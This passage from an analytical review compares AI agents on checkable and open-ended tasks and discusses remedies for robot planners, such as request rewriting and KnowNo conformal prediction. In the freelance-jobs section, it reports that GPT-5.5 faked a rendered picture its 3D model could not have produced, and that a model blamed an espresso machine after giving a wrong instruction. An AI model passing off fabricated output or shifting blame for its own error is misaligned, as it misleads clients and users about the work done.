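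The follow-up tests are more directly relevant to openness. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training. Astra partly rebuilt it and scored higher than any other model, but still lower than the original. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but its result fell short of the original too.

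Giving an agent the paper is close to making a general goal specific. The paper didn't close the gap, so agents evidently had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as finding one. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that knows a good method can still abandon it, as Fable 5.1 did.

### Tasks that software can score and tasks that people must judge

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested models on both checkable and open-ended tasks. For the checkable tasks, they report a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested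 on coding and optimization.

Results were worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This comparison has an advantage over the research studies, because models of the same generation attempted both sets of tasks and there are human benchmarks for some tasks in each set. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks. A count of useful designs can hide this progress, since it stays at zero until a design is good enough for a specialist to want it.

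The two hard tasks are also open in different ways. Designing a test allows almost any choice, whereas scoring an argument requires only a verdict and is hard because the scorer has to know what makes an argument good. Poor results on both suggest weak judgement, which may or may not have much to do with how many answers are acceptable.

### Freelance jobs and office work

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. They include work in architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

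When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results for three newer models, along with the verdicts of an automated judge on two of them:

| Model | Usual budget per project | Passed by human judges | Passed by automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
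| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | |

Some early reports gave 16.1% for Fable 5. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%, and 38 of 240 gives 15.8%, so the center presumably completed the remaining projects later. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may well do better.

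Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. Each of the newer agents also worked with a second agent that criticised every draft as a demanding client might, and revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

The projects vary a good deal in how open-ended they are. One brief asks for a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and for pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. That leaves little room for interpretation, but Fable 5 put little work into the prongs that hold the stone, so its ring still looked unprofessional. Another brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice recording, which leaves most of the artistic decisions to the freelancer. Fable 5's advertisement wouldn't have passed either.

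The center lists music transcription among the jobs that are quick for a professional but still beyond current models, and digital art among those that would take a person hours but that models finish in minutes. If openness were the main thing holding agents back, one would expect the reverse, because a transcription has something close to a single right answer while a picture can succeed in many ways.

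In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of ability.

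### Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

Evidence from real homes is much more limited. In one informal test, a person in London acted as a robot for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tester sent Claude photos of the flat from a phone, asked for instructions on making coffee, and mostly followed them.

Claude had trouble finding the kitchen. Once there, it mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a thermos mug for a French press and a container of cocoa for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood next to it. It then had the tester heat the water in the saucepan on a gas stove. It told them to light the back burner when the pan was on the front one, and never noticed the mistake. The tester eventually moved the pan. Claude hadn't mentioned milk or sugar, and the tester ended up with a cup of black coffee that they didn't enjoy.

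The kitchen had a kettle, but it wasn't in any of the photos, and Claude never asked to see the rest of the room. "Make coffee" leaves the method open, and Claude settled on the first method that the visible objects allowed, which was awkward. This is a small, real example of a planner choosing a harder method. Most of the other mistakes were failures to recognise objects or keep track of where they were, and a more specific request wouldn't have prevented them all. For example, Claude mistook the saucepan for a kettle, so telling it to boil the water in the kettle would have been little help.

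In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) puts Claude's horizon for making coffee at only about two minutes. One way to get a figure like this is to count three mistakes from which Claude couldn't have recovered without help, in a job that would take an experienced person about seven minutes. If such mistakes occur at a constant rate, the length of task that Claude would complete half the time is

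`t = ln(2) × 7/3 ≈ 1.6 minutes`

With only three mistakes to go on, the plausible range is about half a minute to eight minutes. It covers only the uncertainty about one model in one flat, and it depends on which mistakes one counts.

Other people tried the same thing at home. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a smaller and tidier flat. GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made perhaps one mistake in a home where the kitchen was next to the entrance. Someone else reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed badly, and that one of them told the user to press the wrong button on the espresso machine and then suggested reporting the machine as broken.

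Claude's attempt shows that a capable language model can fail at an ordinary household request, and GPT-5.5's shows that a model can succeed with a request just as open. Neither attempt gives a success rate, and no tester repeated the job with more specific instructions, so it is unknown whether the wording mattered. A person also did all the grasping and pouring. A robot would have had many more ways to fail, whatever the request.

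### Length, training and strict judges

Agents do worse on most of these open-ended projects than on tasks that software can check, but the two groups differ in at least three other ways.

Open-ended projects tend to be longer. An agent with a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work will finish a two-hour task 90% of the time and a 40-hour project 13% of the time, however clear the request is. This probably contributes to the failures in research, where a project takes people months. It doesn't explain the freelance results, because agents passed long projects at least as often as short ones. The center therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon for the freelance projects.

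Training is harder to rule out. Developers improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, checking the answers automatically and reinforcing what worked. As METR points out, any task that software can grade can be used this way, so models have probably practised tasks similar to those in benchmarks that are graded automatically. Epoch AI found that recent progress has accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training is easiest. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, perhaps because developers haven't trained models much for that set-up, but the data were too limited to be sure.

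In research and design, openness may still be the cause, since the lack of a complete test makes a task both open-ended and hard to train on. This doesn't apply to a request for warm water in a cup, where the method is open but a simulator can check the result automatically. Developers could train a planner on that request as easily as on the microwave version.

The judges are stricter as well. A program that passes its tests counts as a success even if the code is ugly, but a ring with careless prongs is a failure. The models that led Epoch's first round of office tasks met about two thirds of the marking criteria, which could be called fairly good, or a failure if every task has to reach an employee's standard. The freelance results depend just as heavily on the judge. The automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. In one case GPT-5.5 had used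 an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and anyone who opened the 3D model it supposedly came from could see that the model was too crude to have produced it. For a fair comparison, someone would have to judge the agents' programming as a paying client would.

The best evidence that openness itself adds difficulty is that the research agents gave up on ideas too early and on too little evidence. The length of the task can't explain this, since they stopped exploring within hours and had days left. Strict grading can't explain it either, because the behaviour is visible in the logs however one judges the papers. An agent with a checkable task can see from a failed test that it needs to keep trying, but on an open question it has to decide for itself whether an approach is hopeless or has only had a poor trial. Lack of practice could still be the underlying reason the agents gave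 up too early.

Two findings are the strongest evidence against the view that agents generally do worse because more answers are acceptable. Fable 5 fell short even when it had a working method available, and in the freelance jobs, agents can produce pictures but can't transcribe a tune. A weakness in deciding when to drop an approach fits the evidence better. In a kitchen, this weakness would matter mainly when the first method runs into trouble, for instance when the burner won't light and there is a kettle on the other counter.

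## Experiments that try to close the gap

Watching agents can suggest why they fail, but changing one thing and running them again is a better test. If supplying an object's name restores a planner's score, the missing name was probably the problem. This reasoning works best when a fix changes only one thing, but many of the fixes researchers have tried change several at once.

### Rewriting the request before planning

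Jiang and colleagues found that a planner that took "the heated one" to mean a plate could identify the potato when a person prompted it to think again. They concluded that the model had the ability but didn't use it while planning. Their remedy, task-oriented context cognition, splits the work into two calls to the same model:

1. In the rewriting call, the model receives the conversation and the request, with a warning that the request may contain vague expressions such as "beverages" or "containers". It has to work out which objects they mean and write a clear instruction, with no commentary.
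2. In the planning call, the model receives the clear instruction and chooses from the robot's menu of actions as usual.

"Put a heated one in the sink" should therefore reach the planner as "put a heated potato in the sink".

Jiang and colleagues compared this with three remedies that have no separate step for rewriting the request: a warning that the request may be vague, step-by-step reasoning, and worked examples. The table gives the change in LLaMA3.1-8B's success rate in percentage points, recalculated from the printed error rates. The figures for each level of naming are averages over the three forms of conversation. The last row is for the planner that received only the final request.

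| Remedy | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | −5.2 | −0.3 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Worked examples | −6.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Separate rewriting | +10.5 | +2.8 | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| No conversation, no rewriting | +10.4 | −15.4 | −12.5 | −5.8 |

Only rewriting clearly helped. But it helped most with explicit requests, which had no vague expression for the planner to resolve, and removing the conversation helped those requests just as much. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from shortening the planner's input. Implicit requests depend on the conversation, so for these, rewriting must also have recovered useful information from it.

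Rewriting didn't close the gap between explicit and implicit requests. With the standard conversation, success rose from 46.9% to 59.0% on explicit requests and from 22.1% to 29.3% on implicit ones, so the gap grew from 24.8 points to 29.7. The planner still succeeded only about half as often when requests left out the names.

The errors on implicit requests support the view that finding the object was the main difficulty. When the model could interpret the request separately from planning, the share of runs with the wrong object fell from 54% to 40%. Among runs with the right object, about half failed in execution with or without this change. Having to interpret and plan at once thus explains some of the wrong-object errors, but most remained after the change.

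Jiang and colleagues also tested the remedies on four other small models. Rewriting was again the best remedy for Gemma2-9B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Step-by-step reasoning substantially lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success, and both remedies lowered DeepSeekMath-7B's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeekMath-7B, which specialises in mathematics, follows instructions poorly. Such a model may write a wrong instruction and then produce a plan that follows it.

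Rewriting also added fairly little overhead, increasing the time per planning step by 26% and the amount of text by about 5%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled both and sometimes ran out of time, although a shorter version took less.

### Asking for the user's intent in the same prompt

Luo and colleagues tried a related remedy on three much stronger models. In 100 episodes with implicit instructions, they asked the models to infer what the user wanted, identify the relevant objects in the scene, and describe the desired result before answering. Of these episodes, 61 required a plan or a next step, and the other 39 required a yes-or-no answer about whether a step was complete.

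| Model | Planning score, usual prompt | Planning score, intent prompt | Change | Plans with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | +1.6 | 41 of 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 44 of 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.5 | 36.4 | −3.1 | 39 of 61 |

On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5 and Gemini each gained 5.1 points and Claude lost 5.1, a difference of two questions for each model. With so few episodes, the test could easily miss a small benefit or harm.

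An earlier version of the prompt required the last line to contain a single action. This cut off full plans and spoiled yes-or-no answers, causing large score changes in both directions that were unrelated to how well the model understood the user. Anyone testing a remedy should check for such side effects, especially when the expected benefit is only a few points.

In Luo and colleagues' main results, supplying the goal helped a great deal, while telling the model to infer it made little difference. They conclude that strong models have a real weakness in inferring intent, which prompting can't repair. The evidence is too limited for that conclusion, since they tested one kind of prompt on a small set of episodes.

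Two differences could explain why Jiang and colleagues had more success. They used small models, which may have had more to gain, whereas a model like GPT-5 may already reason about the user's intent without being prompted to. The information missing from their tasks was also easier to recover, because the object's name was in the conversation. In RoboBench, the model has to recognise objects in a picture and infer what a remark about thirst implies. Reasoning about the goal won't help much if the model misidentifies the bottle.

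The remedies also differ in design, because Luo and colleagues kept the reasoning and the plan in one prompt. The closest equivalent in the other study, step-by-step reasoning, raised LLaMA3.1-8B's score by only 0.2 points on average, so the two studies agree on that point. Trying a separate rewriting call on the RoboBench episodes would show whether it also helps strong models.

It isn't obvious how either remedy would help with "warm water in a cup". The request contains no vague reference to an object and no hidden wish, so a model could rewrite it correctly by returning it unchanged. The request also doesn't specify an appliance, and to help with that choice the model would have to add something the user didn't say.

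### How a robot can decide when to ask

When a planner can't infer what the user wants, it can ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for deciding when to do so. It works like this:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene, the request and some examples from other scenes. It writes four different options for the next step.
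2. Software adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options and labels them A to E.
3. The model receives the list and has to say which option is correct. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
4. Software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the user to choose.

A whole sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, and scoring letters instead avoids this problem. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot asked for help 79% of the time with letter scores and every time with sentence scores.

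The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how many options to keep. The designer picks an acceptable error rate, ε, and collects *N* example scenarios of the kind the robot will face. For each one, a person labels the correct option, and software records 1 minus its score. With these *N* values in order from lowest to highest, let *q* be the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule is then

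`keep every option with score ≥ 1 − q`

In a new scenario of the same kind, the remaining options will include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, because low scores for correct options in the examples lower the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made a small adjustment so that the guarantee would very probably hold for all later use of the same set.

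A smaller example shows the calculation. Suppose ε is 0.2 and there are nine example scenarios, in which the correct options scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth-lowest value of 1 minus the score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.30. Now suppose the model gives these invented scores for two requests:

| "Bring me my cup" | "Warm water in a cup" | Score |
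|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | Microwave | 0.45 |
| White cup | Stove | 0.35 |
| Red cup | Kettle | 0.14 |
| All three cups | Coffee machine | 0.04 |
| Not listed | Not listed | 0.02 |

In both cases, two options remain and the robot asks the user. It has to ask whether the user's cup is the blue one or the white one, but asking which appliance to use would waste the user's time because either will do.

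The scores have to add up to 1, so several good options must share the total. A score of 0.45 may mean that the option is probably wrong, or that it is one of several right ones. KnowNo treats both cases the same way. Adding a suitable appliance to the kitchen can therefore make the robot ask more questions, even though it gives the robot another way to succeed.

Ren and colleagues allow for several acceptable options when they set the threshold. For example, either Coke or Pepsi satisfies the request "Bring me a cola". For such examples they use the score of the highest-scoring acceptable option, since the robot needs only one. This can raise the threshold and leave fewer options, but the robot still asks whenever more than one remains, even if all are acceptable.

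*LBAP* (2024) improves on KnowNo's scores by also considering whether each action is feasible. That should help rule out the coffee machine, which can't supply plain warm water, but the stove and the microwave are both feasible. To avoid asking a useless question, the planner would need to judge each option separately and act if all the remaining ones would satisfy the user. It would still have to know whether the user cares which appliance it uses.

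Asking for help improved a robot's plans in an office kitchen. The robot chose a correct plan 62% of the time when it never asked, and 87% of the time with KnowNo, a method that lets it ask. It asked for help in 67% of trials with KnowNo, while a simpler way of selecting options needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. In another test, a robot using KnowNo had to sort three toy food items by the user's tastes, and it asked at least once in 92% of trials. It would have many more occasions to ask during a 17-step plan for warming water.

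Answers can make up for a planner's poor judgement as well as for a gap in the request, so the improvement doesn't show that all the failed requests lacked information. One request was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. A user who answers "the plastic one" may only be telling the robot something it should have known. Pu and colleagues' office experiments, which used a simulated user, give clearer evidence on this point.

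### Which kitchen questions are worth asking

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen requests and divided the ambiguous ones by what the robot needs to know:

- Preference (42%): The user asks for coffee in a mug, and the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. The robot should ask which to use.
- Common sense (42.5%): The user wants bread toasted but doesn't mention the toaster. The robot should work this out for itself.
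- Safety (15.5%): The user wants buffalo wings heated on a plate, and only some of the plates are safe in the microwave. The robot should normally choose a safe one without asking, although an unnecessary question is more forgivable here.

The warm-water request is a preference case if the user dislikes microwaved water, but otherwise it fits none of the three categories well. Ivanova and colleagues say that each of their ambiguous requests has one intended interpretation, and that they left out requests like "Bring me something sweet". The safety example comes closest to a free choice, because any microwave-safe plate will do.

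They tested several methods on 800 requests. An ideal robot would ask about every preference and almost nothing else. These are some of the actual rates of asking:

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| *LBAP*, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
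| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Model labels its own answer certain or uncertain, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LofreeCP, a version of conformal prediction, has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers vary. With this method, GPT-4 asked about clear requests slightly more often than about preferences. None of the methods in the table made models ask noticeably more often when a question was needed than when it wasn't.

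These results partly reflect the use of old models, but the set-up may also be at fault. Ivanova and colleagues set the target success rate at 80%, but for clear requests, the options that KnowNo kept with GPT-4 contained only 9% of the keywords expected in a correct action. When GPT-4 gave a single answer and labelled it certain or uncertain, the figure was 69%. Keywords are a rough measure, but a properly calibrated set of options should do much better than 9%. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on Ren and colleagues' own tasks, it worked about as well as before, so the problem may lie in adapting it to the new tasks.

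The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the methods could tell a clear request from its ambiguous partner. According to the text, only LofreeCP did so in at least 10% of pairs, but a table lists KnowNo at between 16% and 40% with its usual set-up. It is safer to judge the methods by their rates of asking, which are poor.

Training a model might work better than setting a threshold on an existing model's scores. Ivanova and colleagues recommend training, but Ren and colleagues had little success when they tried fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on their own tasks. Even with thousands of examples, it very rarely chose the correct option and overfitted, learning the training examples but not how to handle new ones. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so this result is poor evidence of what training could achieve today.

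The training examples would need to distinguish useful questions from useless ones. If they rewarded a robot for asking whenever it could see two ways to proceed, it would learn to ask whether to heat water in the microwave or on the stove. It should learn to ask when the answer would affect whether the user is satisfied. Both kinds of example could come from the same kitchen, with one user who dislikes microwaved water and another who doesn't care.

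### Choosing one method and keeping to it

When a planner is free to use any appliance, a more promising remedy is to have it choose one before planning. Oota and colleagues tested something similar by making agents carry out the plans they had declared. This helped Gemma-4 a great deal on household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 somewhat and Qwen3.6 hardly at all (see the discussion of planning theory).

DeepSeek-V4's success rose much further, from 48% to 92%, when it could try several plans and a judge picked the most promising run. Oota and colleagues present the rise as a benefit of executing plans properly, but extra attempts could account for most of it. Three independent attempts at its 56% success rate with one fixed plan would include at least one success

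`1 − 0.44^3 ≈ 91%`

of the time. The rise from 48% to 56% is a better guide to what keeping to a plan is worth for this model.

A robot in a real kitchen also can't always start again. If it spills the water or puts a cold pan on top of the cup, its next plan has to account for that. It could test its plans in a simulator first, but the usefulness of those tests would depend on how closely the simulator matched the kitchen.

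Helping the models choose a planning mode had mixed results. Oota and colleagues showed them examples of tasks paired with modes. Where the examples helped, success rose by 0.4 to 16 points. Without examples, always using the best single mode beat the models' own choices on every benchmark. The equivalent for a kitchen robot would be a default, such as using the microwave unless there is a reason not to.

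None of these experiments compares a general goal with a specific one. Oota and colleagues' agents committed to a way of organising their work, and the rewriting and intent prompts dealt with unclear wishes. Petruzzellis and colleagues varied retrieval and verification on both warm-water requests. Gemini scored highest on each request with both features switched on, but neither feature makes a planner commit to an appliance.

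Separate rewriting could test the idea, raised earlier, of adding the planner's own choice of appliance to the request. In one call it would choose, and in the next it would plan for "warm water in a cup using the stove", or whichever appliance it had chosen. The invented figures used earlier, with success rates of 90% for the microwave, 60% for the stove and 70% for the kettle, give an idea of what to expect. Suppose that leaving out the appliance's name lowers each rate by 10 points:

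| Request given to the planner | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Warm water in a cup | 64% |
| The same, with the planner's own choice of appliance added | 74% |
| Warm water in a cup using the microwave | 90% |

The 10-point gain from adding the planner's own choice of appliance would measure how much naming an appliance helps, unless some of the gain came from fewer mixed plans. The remaining 16 points would come from the planner choosing harder appliances.

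The planner could also write one plan for each appliance and use the first that passes a check. If the three plans succeeded or failed independently at the original rates, and the check never made a mistake, at least one would work

`1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 99%`

of the time. Three independent microwave plans would do slightly better in this example, but they would all fail if the microwave was broken. Real checks also make mistakes, as when the validator in the warm-water study rejected many steps of a plan that worked. With a reasonably accurate check, though, a planner could benefit from a general goal by trying another appliance when its first plan won't work.
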